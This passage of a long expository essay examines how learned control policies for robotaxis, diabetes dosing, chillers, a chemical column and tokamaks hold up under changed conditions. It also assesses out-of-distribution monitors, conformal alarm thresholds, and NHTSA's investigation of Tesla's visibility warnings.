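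Even if most incidents came after the correction, the weekly rate may have fallen. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before the correction was complete and 30 in the next 50 weeks. Then 60 per cent came afterwards, although the weekly rate fell from 2.5 to 0.6. Outsiders can't work out the rate without the real numbers. The later incidents show that the cars could still pass stopped buses after the correction, whether because it was incomplete or because the software had another fault with the same result.

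### Changing the scene, season, weather, time and traffic

The recalls describe single events and don't show how often a policy works when conditions change. A simulator can test this by changing one condition at a time. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) trained small driving networks on camera images and tested them in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. Most of the networks were trained on daytime summer drives on rural roads, in dry weather, with other cars around. The tests changed one, two or three of five conditions: the scene, season, weather, time of day, and whether the road had cars or animals.

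The table shows the percentage of test drives that four of the policies completed. The best policy used image features from BLIP-2, a large network already trained on a wide range of pictures and text, and learned only how to drive from those features. Two others, each with a different kind of network, learned from the driving images alone. The fourth received the 16 most recent images instead of one.

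| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with BLIP-2 features | 100 | 89 | 88 | 90 |
| Transformer, driving images only | 100 | 63 | 56 | 49 |
| Convolutional network, driving images only | 100 | 41 | 41 | 39 |
| Transformer, 16 recent images | 61 | 61 | 46 | 37 |

Three policies had perfect scores under the training conditions but very different scores after one change, so testing them only under the training conditions would not have revealed the difference. Broad pretraining made the largest difference. The recent images didn't help, although the half second of driving they covered may be too short to reveal much about changed conditions.

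On average, moving from rural to urban roads and moving from day to night each reduced success by 31 per cent. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10 per cent, and rain reduced it by 7 per cent. Moving from autumn to spring reduced it by 85 per cent, but that figure probably comes from a network trained on a single recording, so it may reflect the lack of data more than the season.

The effect of two changes together wasn't the sum of their separate effects. Switching to both urban roads and night-time driving reduced average success by 29 per cent, slightly less than either change did alone. On urban roads, the BLIP-2 policy's success fell to 61 per cent by day but only to 85 per cent at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may make some features easier to see. Another possible reason is that the daytime and night-time scenes, which come from recordings of real drives,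 show different roads. Some other combinations were much worse, such as changing both spring to summer and day to night, which reduced success by 81 per cent.

The advice on training data also needs qualifying. With summer recordings only, going from five to fourteen raised average success in changed conditions by about 5 percentage points, from 52.4 to 57.2 per cent. The larger gain of 11.8 points comes from comparing the policy trained on fourteen summer recordings with one trained on five spring recordings, which averaged 45.4 per cent, so it also reflects the difference in season. A policy trained on snowy winter roads averaged 50.9 per cent over all changed conditions, slightly worse than the 52.4 per cent for one trained in summer. After one change, the winter policy succeeded 98 per cent of the time and the summer policy 65 per cent. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because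 each change starts from the policy's own training conditions and the two policies were therefore tested in different conditions.

Adding a second training condition, rural roads at night, raised the BLIP-2 policy's success rate on urban roads by day from 60.6 to 70.1 per cent. Its success rate under the original conditions fell only from 100 to 98.3 per cent.

These policies are far from ready for a road. A test drive lasted 200 steps at 30 steps a second, or less than seven seconds. A policy that fails in one of every ten such drives would fail about once a minute. The BLIP-2 policy also took 2.4 seconds to compute each command, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. Policies using two faster feature networks, DINO and CLIP, took about 40 and 70 milliseconds and averaged 84 and 86 per cent in changed conditions.

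The study also tests a different problem from the one behind Waymo's recalls. Its five changes mostly alter how the road looks, and the car should still keep in its lane. The recalls involved construction zones and school buses, where the car had to behave differently from usual. A policy could score well on every combination of season, weather and light and still drive between the cones in a construction zone.

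### What the crash rates show

The best argument for these cars is that they seem to crash much less often than people do. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cites company figures of 80 per cent fewer crashes causing injuries than human drivers, and 91 per cent fewer causing serious injuries. Waymo's cars also had 92 per cent fewer accidents involving pedestrians. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95 per cent fewer serious crashes.

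These figures suggest that frozen software can be part of a service that is much safer than human driving on average. But they come from the company itself, and none is specific to freeway closures. Crash rates also measure the whole service, including the remote staff and the people who decide where the cars may go. When Waymo keeps its cars away from roads that might flood, its crash rate may improve even though the policy handles water no better.

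An average can also hide very poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles on ordinary roads and ten per million miles near closed lanes. A robotaxi has 0.2 on ordinary roads, but 200 near closed lanes, which is 20 times the human rate. If one mile in 10,000 is near a closed lane, the averages are

- human drivers: 0.9999 × 1 + 0.0001 × 10 = 1.001
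- robotaxis: 0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 200 = 0.220

The robotaxi still has 78 per cent fewer crashes overall. If it did as well near closed lanes as elsewhere, the figure would be 80 per cent, and a 2-point difference would be easy to miss.

The collision rate near closed lanes is unknown, and the lack of collisions there is weaker evidence of a low rate than it might seem. If each of the eleven closed-lane events in the autumn had independently carried a 20 per cent chance of a collision, there would still have been a 9 per cent chance of no collisions (0.8^11). The events were probably not independent, since three of the cars entered the same closure.

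Human drivers make these mistakes too. Waymo's safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses when it reviewed the school-bus problem, but the figures aren't in the filing. A crash by itself also doesn't show that the software did worse than a person would have. Federal investigators are still examining a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Determining whether robotaxis are worse than people in construction zones or beside school buses would require counting both encounters and failures for each kind of driver.

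## Evidence from industrial plants and medical control

Waymo's filings do not specify which parts of the software were learned or what the training covered. Both are known in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to manage the diabetes of one simulated patient, then ran them on others without retraining.

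The policy receives readings from a glucose sensor and a record of recent insulin and meals, and it recommends food and extra doses of insulin. Patients differ in how quickly they absorb insulin and how strongly it lowers their blood glucose, and the policy can't observe either.

Kwon and colleagues compared eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which maximise a reward while keeping a separate penalty below a limit. They trained nine policies with each algorithm, one for each combination of three age groups and three conditions (type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one). They trained each policy on a single patient and tested it on nine others.

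The table shows the averages. Time in range is the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The risk index rises as glucose moves towards dangerous levels. Training required a time in range above 80 per cent and a risk index below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, unseen patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, unseen patients |
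|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

All seven algorithms that met both requirements on the training patients failed both on unseen patients. On average, they lost about 10 percentage points of time in range, or about two and a half hours a day. PCPO never learned to control glucose, so its performance could not fall much.

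The gap might be smaller in practice than in this study. Kwon and colleagues used one training patient per group because real patient data are scarce, but a manufacturer could train on many simulated patients, and the robot-arm results suggest that this would help. The evaluation also ran for seven simulated days, while training episodes lasted one, so the longer runs may account for some of the loss.

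### Why a constraint met in training can fail later

These algorithms require that

- average total cost over the training episodes ≤ limit

The average covers only the simulated patient. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers that patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the policy learns to give (glucose − 120)/50 units. At a reading of 270, it gives 3 units and glucose falls to the target of 120. In a patient whose glucose falls by 80 per unit, the same 3 units lower it from 270 to 30, which is dangerously low. More training on the first patient would never reveal this, because the rule is exactly right for that patient.

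Feedback helps only when the dose was too small. If a unit lowers glucose by just 25, the first dose leaves glucose at 195, and the next dose makes up some of the difference. The scooter's motor could push either way, but a pump can't remove insulin, so after an overdose this policy can only recommend food.

A limit on an average also allows some bad episodes on the training patient if enough good ones offset them. Schoellig and colleagues classify such limits as soft constraints.

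### A filter that forecasts each patient's glucose

Kwon and colleagues then left the policies unchanged and added a filter. A second network forecasts the patient's glucose for each of the policy's preferred doses. If the forecast for a dose falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the filter makes the policy less likely to choose that dose. If glucose is already below 60 mg/dL, the filter blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrate. The forecasting network combines a fixed set of learned patterns in proportions calculated from the patient's recent data. This is in-context adaptation, so the complete system adapts to the patient even though the policy doesn't.

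The largest gains in time in range came in type 2 diabetes with a pump, where PPO-Lag rose by 14 points to 93 per cent and CPO by 13.5 points to 95 per cent. In type 1 diabetes, six algorithms gained about 6 points on average and the other two gained nothing. In type 2 without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose varied more than before with three of the algorithms.

A simpler filter with fixed thresholds often did worse than no filter. It gave a large dose for high glucose, which lowered glucose too far, then recommended a meal for the resulting low, which raised it again. The forecasting filter had a milder version of this problem. It overreacted to small amounts of noise between 60 and 80 mg/dL, so Kwon and colleagues turned off its forecasts in that range and relied on the policy, even though readings below 70 already count as too low.

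They also prove that if the forecast is too high by more than 10 mg/dL at most 5 per cent of the time, a dose that passes the threshold of 80 keeps true glucose above 70 at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee depends on the forecasts staying accurate for new patients. In the simulator, the forecasts were off by about 3 mg/dL on average over two hours. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that an unannounced meal or acute stress could invalidate the forecasts, and the study included no real patients.

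### How process plants change

Industrial plants differ from one another, as patients do, and each plant also changes with age. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes such changes in chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings. Chillers lose capacity over months or years as mineral scale, biofilm, dirt and corrosion build up on their heat exchangers (fouling). Even good maintenance can cause sudden shifts, because cleaning restores the lost capacity at once and recalibrating temperature sensors that have drifted slowly makes their readings jump. The software that passed the learned controller's settings to the equipment also changed several times during the trial.

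Conditions in chemical plants also change in other ways. A catalyst loses activity with use, so the same temperature yields less product. The composition of the feedstock varies. Start-up and shutdown involve temperatures and levels that never occur in steady running, and they require different sequences of actions, so a policy trained on logs of normal production has very little data on these conditions or actions.

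Fouling can turn a stable plant into an unstable one. For example, suppose the reaction in a reactor gives off 1,000 kilowatts at the working temperature, and 30 more for each extra degree. The cooling system removes 40 kilowatts for each degree the coolant is colder than the reactor, so the coolant must be 25 degrees colder. If the reactor warms by a degree, cooling increases by 40 kilowatts and heating by only 30, so the temperature falls back.

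Fouling then reduces the cooling from 40 kilowatts per degree to 28. The controller can still hold the reactor at its usual temperature by making the coolant about 36 degrees colder, so the temperature reading looks normal. But each extra degree in the reactor now adds 30 kilowatts of heat and only 28 of cooling, so the temperature keeps climbing unless the coolant is adjusted. A stuck sensor can prevent that adjustment, which was only a nuisance when the reactor settled by itself but is now dangerous.

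### Cooling buildings and data centres

Luo and colleagues, a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane, ran a learned controller on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Its neural networks used 50 measurements and 12 proposed settings to predict energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings, discarded any that the networks predicted would break a limit, and usually picked the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use.

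The team retrained the networks every day on all the data up to that day, partly because the equipment, sensors and weather kept changing. The trial is therefore poor evidence that a frozen policy can cope with a year of fouling. The daily retraining suggests that the engineers running the plant did not want to depend on one.

Their early models had a problem like the sealed boiler's. The existing rule-based controller had produced most of the data, and it chose nearly the same settings every time. The networks therefore learned to predict from the measurements alone, which made them accurate on the logged data but useless for choosing a setting. The team found the problem by testing the networks against known relationships, such as the energy wasted by running too many chillers at low load. They eventually trained only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although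 they had about ten times as much from the rule-based controller.

The controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its settings, and the building's management system checked each command and could change it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the controller handed control back to the old rules when no safe action was available.

The old rule-based controller and the new learned one ran on alternate days for three months at each site. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the other building, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the old one. The savings were smaller in hot weather and under heavy load, when the machines were near full capacity. Both trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons.

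An earlier system controlled cooling in Google's data centres. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) says it collects data from thousands of sensors every five minutes, uses neural networks to predict the effects of possible cooling actions, and chooses the most efficient action that satisfies safety constraints. The economics survey does not count this as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source, though Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the data-centre one. For safety, the label matters less than the use of learned predictions to choose the settings. Luo and colleagues add that cooling demand in a data centre is relatively stable, which makes it an easier place to start.

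### Two valves on a distillation column

The longest run was at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning policy on a simulator of the column to adjust the valves instead.

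From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the policy controlled the valves for 840 hours without a manual takeover or a batch that missed its specification. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it then ran for most of a year, through changes of about 40 degrees in outside temperature, and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an ENEOS manager said that by 2026 the policy had been in use for more than four years without problems related to the model. The article adds that the composition of the feedstock changed daily.

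The published accounts suggest that the policy stayed fixed between versions, but not that the plant used a single version throughout. Yokogawa's 2023 statement says the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after that year's shutdown, and that staff were still refining the model. The old version may have been usable after the shutdown, but the plant didn't rely on it for the full four years.

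For six months before the policy took direct control, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. Once it had control, rule-based limits constrained its commands, and operators could switch it off. The plant's existing alarms also stayed active, as did its interlocks, which are separate devices that shut equipment down when a reading crosses a limit. During the 35 days, some operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the policy, because it moved the valves in ways they would not have thought of.

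This is probably the best evidence that a largely fixed policy can work through seasons, maintenance and varying feedstock. But it comes from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. It also covers only two valves on one column, which ENEOS picked because they had a clear control problem and useful data.

### Plasma in tokamaks

A tokamak holds an extremely hot gas, or plasma, in a ring-shaped magnetic field to fuse atomic nuclei. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) tested an explicitly frozen policy in simulation. The policy adjusted the plasma's current, heating and shape twice a second to reach targets for stored energy and the safety factor, a measure of the magnetic field's twist that helps engineers judge stability.

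The researchers then changed several parts of the simulated physics together, including how heat escapes, how dense the plasma is and how much of the heating it absorbs. The policy's typical error was 3.2 per cent in the training simulator and 5.3 and 4.3 per cent in two altered ones. The tests used different sets of targets, so the comparison is rough, but the policy clearly kept most of its accuracy. Many of its misses in the training simulator came at high energies, where current and heating had already reached their maximum.

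Choi and colleagues also added a constant error to the energy reading. When the target was 270 megajoules and the sensor read 50 too high, the policy cut the heating until the reading returned to about 273. The true energy was then about 223, or 17 per cent too low. When the sensor read 50 too low, the true energy rose to about 318. The test establishes, as intended, that the policy responds to measurements instead of replaying memorised settings. But because this policy's commands are small changes that add up over time, the reading also returns close to its target and hides the fault, as it did on the biased scooter with an integrator.

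Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, used a policy trained in simulation to control the plasma's height on a real machine. A tall plasma drifts up or down ever faster unless something corrects it, and losing control of it can put severe electromagnetic forces on the vessel. The team added an integral term outside the network to compensate for differences between the simulator and the machine. The policy controlled the plasma during part of each of more than ten runs and kept it steady every time. In seven representative runs, the plasma's average distance from the target was typically 1 to 5 millimetres, about the same as with the conventional controller, and the policy required less control effort from the coils.

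Conventional control often fails on this machine. In an earlier series of 251 runs, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma, and loss of vertical position caused 77 per cent of those. But about ten successes in limited windows are not enough to show that the learned policy loses the plasma less often than conventional control.

The time available to override a failing policy varies greatly between these plants. An operator can review a valve setting that changes every 15 minutes. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), about another tokamak, notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds, so any override there has to be automatic.

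### Official advice on drift and override

In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its Australian counterpart, published advice on AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) warns that models may become less accurate as they receive data unlike their training data, and that changes to a production process can cause this. The agencies call this model drift, although when the weights are frozen, the change is in the plant.

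They advise operators to set safe bounds for the equipment, watch for drift, and choose in advance the threshold for returning to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". In their view, large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in plants.

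The advice is voluntary and lets each operator set the thresholds. The agencies recognise that manual control is a useful fallback only if staff can still do it, and that staff lose the skill when software does the work. At Yokkaichi, staff who once moved the valves every 15 minutes now rarely need to. The continued training that the agencies call for therefore becomes more important as the policy performs better.

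### How much a clean record proves

None of these accounts traces a serious industrial accident to a learned controller, and the agencies' guidance cites no such case. This is weak evidence that learned controllers are safe.

There is little operating experience by which to judge these controllers. A controller that caused accidents at random at an average rate of 0.75 a year would still have a 5 per cent chance of running for four years without one. Designers of hazardous plants set targets such as less than one major accident in 10,000 years. Showing by experience alone that a controller meets that target would take about 30,000 plant-years without an accident. The guidance also describes machine learning on the plant floor mostly as a way to spot faults, predict maintenance needs and advise operators. Its examples closer to control are small pre-trained models that balance loads or help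 to keep equipment in a known safe state.

The learned controllers that do act have had limited control. The ENEOS policy, for example, could move its two valves only within limits. A wrong setting in a chiller plant usually makes a building too warm or raises its electricity bill.

Independent protection can also hide a policy's faults. If a policy drives a reactor towards a dangerous state once a year, and the interlock fails to act once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the expected rate is one accident in 1,000 years, even though the policy is bad. The number of times an interlock or an operator had to intervene would be a much better measure of the policy than the number of accidents. The Yokkaichi trial's 35 days without a manual takeover are useful evidence of this kind, but the period is short.

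Reporting may also be incomplete. Robotaxi recalls are public, but a factory may never disclose a bad command that an interlock caught. Even after an accident, investigators might record that a valve was in the wrong position without asking how the software that moved it was trained.

Interlocks and the policies' narrow authority seem to explain much of the clean record at Yokkaichi and in the cooled buildings. These safeguards weaken the case that the policies are dangerous where they now run, because the argument against relying on frozen weights applies only when nothing effectively checks the commands. They give little reassurance about a policy with wider authority, or one whose interlock reads the same faulty sensor as the policy.

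## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and falling back safely

Defenders of frozen policies argue that a monitor can detect when conditions have moved away from the training distribution and hand control to something safer before anyone gets hurt. If this worked reliably, the policy's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions would hardly matter, because the policy wouldn't be in control. Detecting such a change is harder for a robot or a car than for a chemical plant, where an interlock acts when one reading crosses one limit. A camera image contains no single number that becomes dangerous at a known value.

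### How a monitor scores what it sees

One method is to train several networks and check whether they agree. Suppose five cruise-control networks learned from the same roads, with slopes of up to 6 per cent, but started from different random weights. On a 5 per cent slope, their throttle settings are 0.49, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. On a 12 per cent slope, the settings are 0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.35. An alarm triggered by a standard deviation above 0.05 would sound only on the steeper slope.

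Disagreement between networks doesn't reveal unfamiliar conditions when training leads them all to the same mistake. Five boiler networks trained only on sealed loops could all learn to follow the pressure gauge, and after a leak they would all heat the water to 90 degrees.

A density score, which measures how common an input was in the training data, would do better here. Suppose a small leak lowers the pressure by 0.1 bar, so the gauges show 60 degrees and 1.3 bar. Each reading is ordinary on its own, since 1.3 bar is the normal pressure at 50 degrees. But if the pressure in a sealed loop normally stays within about 0.01 bar of the value expected for its temperature, this deviation is ten times larger than that.

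Camera images contain too many numbers for a direct calculation like this, so engineers usually have a network summarise each image first. Alternatively, they train a network to compress images and rebuild them. It learns to rebuild images like those in training well, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt image suggests something unfamiliar. Some networks also rebuild unfamiliar images well, so the monitor misses them.

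A score for the present moment can also come too late. Kang describes a drone that sees no obstacle in its next step and flies on until it can no longer turn before a tree. The same can happen with unfamiliar states, so Kang's method scores an action by the least familiar point that the system will have to pass through afterwards, even if it chooses well:

- G(s, a) = max(−log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′))

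Here P is the density of state s and action a in the training data, s′ is the next state, and a′ is an action available there. Suppose the current action has a density of 0.1, but every action available afterwards has a density of 0.001. The negative logarithms of these densities are 2.3 and 6.9. If the designer sets the cut-off at a density of 0.01, or 4.6 on this scale, the action passes on its ordinary density score of 2.3 but fails on G, which is at least 6.9.

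A simulated hopping robot in Kang's tests fell over with a loose cut-off and stood still with a strict one. The function G has to be learned from data, so distribution shift can make it wrong too.

Other monitors are designed to predict whether the task will fail. Engineers run the policy many times, record how each run ends, and train a second network to estimate the outcome from what is happening now. This requires recordings of failures, which are expensive or dangerous to collect on real machines.

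### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the score that triggers the alarm, with a guarantee. For example, an engineer records 99 normal runs that were not used to train the monitor and notes the highest score in each. The engineer then sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and sets the alarm threshold at the 95th.

Suppose another normal run then begins. If the 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to have come in any order, the new run's highest score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It can exceed the threshold only if it ranks among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm during the run is at most 5 per cent. This limit holds for any scoring method, even a poor one.

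The guarantee therefore limits false alarms while conditions stay the same, but does not limit missed shifts. An engineer could calibrate on failed runs instead, which would limit missed failures, but only those like the recorded ones. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) warn that the guarantee may not hold when the deployment distribution changes or when successive moments of a run depend on one another. They call their own threshold a calibration rule and make no safety guarantee.

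No detector is guaranteed to catch every shift. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Zhen Fang, Yixuan Li and colleagues (2022) prove that in several general settings, no method that learns only from familiar data can come close to the best possible detector across all the unfamiliar data it might encounter. These settings include some in which familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. The paper also identifies narrower conditions under which this is possible.

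Suppose the tilt readings of a healthy self-balancing scooter are spread evenly between −5 and 5 degrees, and those of a scooter with a weak motor between −10 and 10. Half of the second scooter's readings overlap with the healthy range, so a detector that checks one reading at a time and never raises a false alarm must miss that half. A longer series of readings would reveal the weak motor, but not a constant sensor bias that an integrator has hidden.

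### Rare shifts and false alarms

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms if dangerous shifts are rare. Suppose a car's monitor checks for dangerous shifts once a minute, and one minute in 10,000 involves one. In 100,000 minutes of driving, or about four and a half years at an hour a day, there are 10 such minutes. The table shows three possible settings of the alarm.

| Share of shifts caught | False alarms per normal minute | Shifts caught | Shifts missed | False alarms |
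|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 100 |
| 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 3 | 10 |

At the most sensitive setting, only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Moving from the middle setting to the most sensitive one catches 0.9 more shifts but adds 900 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed shift is at least 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. That could easily be true if an alarm only makes the car slow down a little. If it makes the car stop on a motorway, the false alarms could cause more crashes than the shifts would. If an alarm requires a person to take over, there is also a risk that people who have heard a hundred false alarms may ignore the next one.

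### Why novelty is the wrong target

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs perfectly would still make many mistakes in predicting failure, because unfamiliar inputs are often harmless and familiar ones can come before a failure. A purple lorry is new to most driving policies, but they can follow it as they would a white one.

Mahato and Ren tested OpenVLA, a policy for robot arms, in simulation. With normal camera images, the policy failed in 43 of 100 runs, and a perfect novelty detector would have missed all 43 failures. With altered colours, it never failed in 100 runs, so the same detector would have raised 100 needless alarms. Wrong colours wouldn't be expected to improve the policy, so the runs may have differed in some other way. The first result still shows that a policy can fail often without any shift in conditions.

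Failure prediction avoids this problem in principle, because it predicts the outcome directly. But the predictor is trained on particular failures and may miss others.

### Two monitors for robot arms

Mahato and Ren kept OpenVLA's weights frozen and trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity to pick out the last 15 steps before a failure. To cause failures, they covered part of the camera image with a black rectangle, which cut the policy's success rate from 57 to 17 per cent. In the failed runs, the classifier distinguished the steps just before failure from much earlier ones with a score of 0.972, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another monitor, which made small changes to each image and checked how much the policy's commands varied, scored 0.496.

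But 0.972 doesn't make the classifier a good alarm. When Mahato and Ren set its threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with clear images, it gave an average of 3.3 warnings per such run. Some of those warnings may have been right, since the policy often failed with clear images, but each run can fail only once. Steps just before failure are also rare, and only about 35 per cent of the steps the classifier flagged in failed runs, averaged over possible thresholds, came just before failure.

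The classifier did much worse, at 0.689, on failures caused by a shaking camera image, a type of failure it had not trained on. Its training and test runs also had the same tasks and starting positions. The experiment shows that the network's activity contains information about coming failures, but it is weak evidence that the classifier could predict a failure in a new situation.

In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) built a monitor that also corrects the robot. At each moment it scores how well the camera can see the target object, how closely the image resembles those in the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is placed to grasp. A small network combines the scores, weighting them differently at different stages because the gripper inevitably hides the object during a grasp.

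A second network then estimates the lowest combined score between now and the end of the run. If the coming scores were 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4, the right estimate would be about −0.1. The monitor treats a negative estimate as a warning and makes up to ten small changes to the command, each in the direction that raises the estimate fastest.

The networks needed examples of failure. To avoid breaking a real arm, Ahmed and Begum made a simulated copy of the scene from 100 photographs. They ran the policy in it about 500 times per task, with objects moved and noise added, and about 40 per cent of those runs failed.

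In tests, the monitor missed 0.84 per cent of unsafe situations, gave false alarms in 1.58 per cent of safe ones, and gave its warnings an average of 0.41 seconds in advance. On a real arm with the objects out of their usual places, the policy alone succeeded in roughly 20 to 25 per cent of runs on two tasks. With the monitor, it succeeded in all 50 runs of each, though 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6 per cent.

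These error rates suit a monitor that only adjusts commands. The arm receives 20 commands a second, so a false-alarm rate of 1.58 per cent would mean roughly one false alarm every three seconds. Small adjustments that often are harmless, but emergency stops would make the robot useless. The 0.41-second lead time also suits a slow arm better than a fast vehicle, since a car at 100 km/h travels 11 metres in that time.

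Ahmed and Begum compared their monitor with others on the same data. Disagreement among five separately trained policies scored 0.525, barely better than guessing, because when the policy failed the five tended to choose the same wrong action. A learned barrier function, which marks states as safe or unsafe, scored 0.987. But a monitor that is very good at detecting trouble can still be nearly useless for getting out of it. When the monitor used the barrier function to choose corrections, only 6.9 per cent worked, because in most unsafe states the function gave almost no indication of which way was safer.

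The results for *TAIL-Safe* apply to objects moved by up to 5 centimetres and turned by up to 30 degrees. Beyond that, the monitor's estimates become unreliable, so it may fail in the conditions least familiar to the policy. Its simulated copy also somewhat overestimated success, predicting it for 8 per cent of the grasps that failed on the real arm.

### Tesla's visibility warnings

The best-documented case of a monitor on public roads is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while a driver supervises. The driver is expected to take over if FSD can't handle a situation.

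Tesla's cars used to rely on both cameras and radar, but in mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. Sun glare, fog and dust can blind a camera, so Tesla developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to warn the driver when the cameras can't see well. Tesla sent the system to existing and new cars in a software update.

On 17 October 2024, the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation of an estimated 2.4 million cars. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a car using FSD entered an area with glare, fog or airborne dust. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

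By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says that, in the crashes the agency had reviewed, the detector missed common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

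The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detector the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA also believed that gaps in Tesla's data might have led to under-reporting of such crashes.

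On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars. According to Chakraborty's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (2026), the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, but the step is not a finding that the cars are defective. The analysis covers both the original and updated detectors, and six more recent incidents that may be related.

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla about the same trade-offs as in the table of false alarms. It asks how often two versions of the detector were right and wrong, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in their training data. The detector therefore seems to be a learned network too, with its own training distribution. NHTSA also asks which poor-visibility conditions the system can't recognise, and whether changes that reduced false braking made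 it miss more real hazards. It requests all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us".

In a separate investigation of 695,000 Teslas, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted 25,900 incidents of false braking, typically a sudden loss of 10 to 20 miles per hour at highway speed with nothing ahead. The regulator found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026. Some of the data matched the move to cameras alone, and reports fell substantially in the years after software changes in 2022. This braking is a different function from the visibility warnings, but it shows the pressure on a developer who receives thousands of complaints about false alarms and may never hear about the few missed hazards.

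A supervising driver is a poor fallback if the warning comes late. At 100 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react travels 42 metres before braking and about 51 more while braking hard. To stop before hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver needs a warning at least 93 metres away, or 3.4 seconds before the car would reach it. NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. It asks Tesla why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Elon Musk's claim that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

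Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA gave the company more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

Nine crashes among millions of cars show that a car with a frozen policy, a monitor and a human supervisor can still crash in ordinary glare or fog. We can't tell from these crashes how often the detector fails, because nobody has published how many times it successfully warned a driver.

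### A simple controller that takes over

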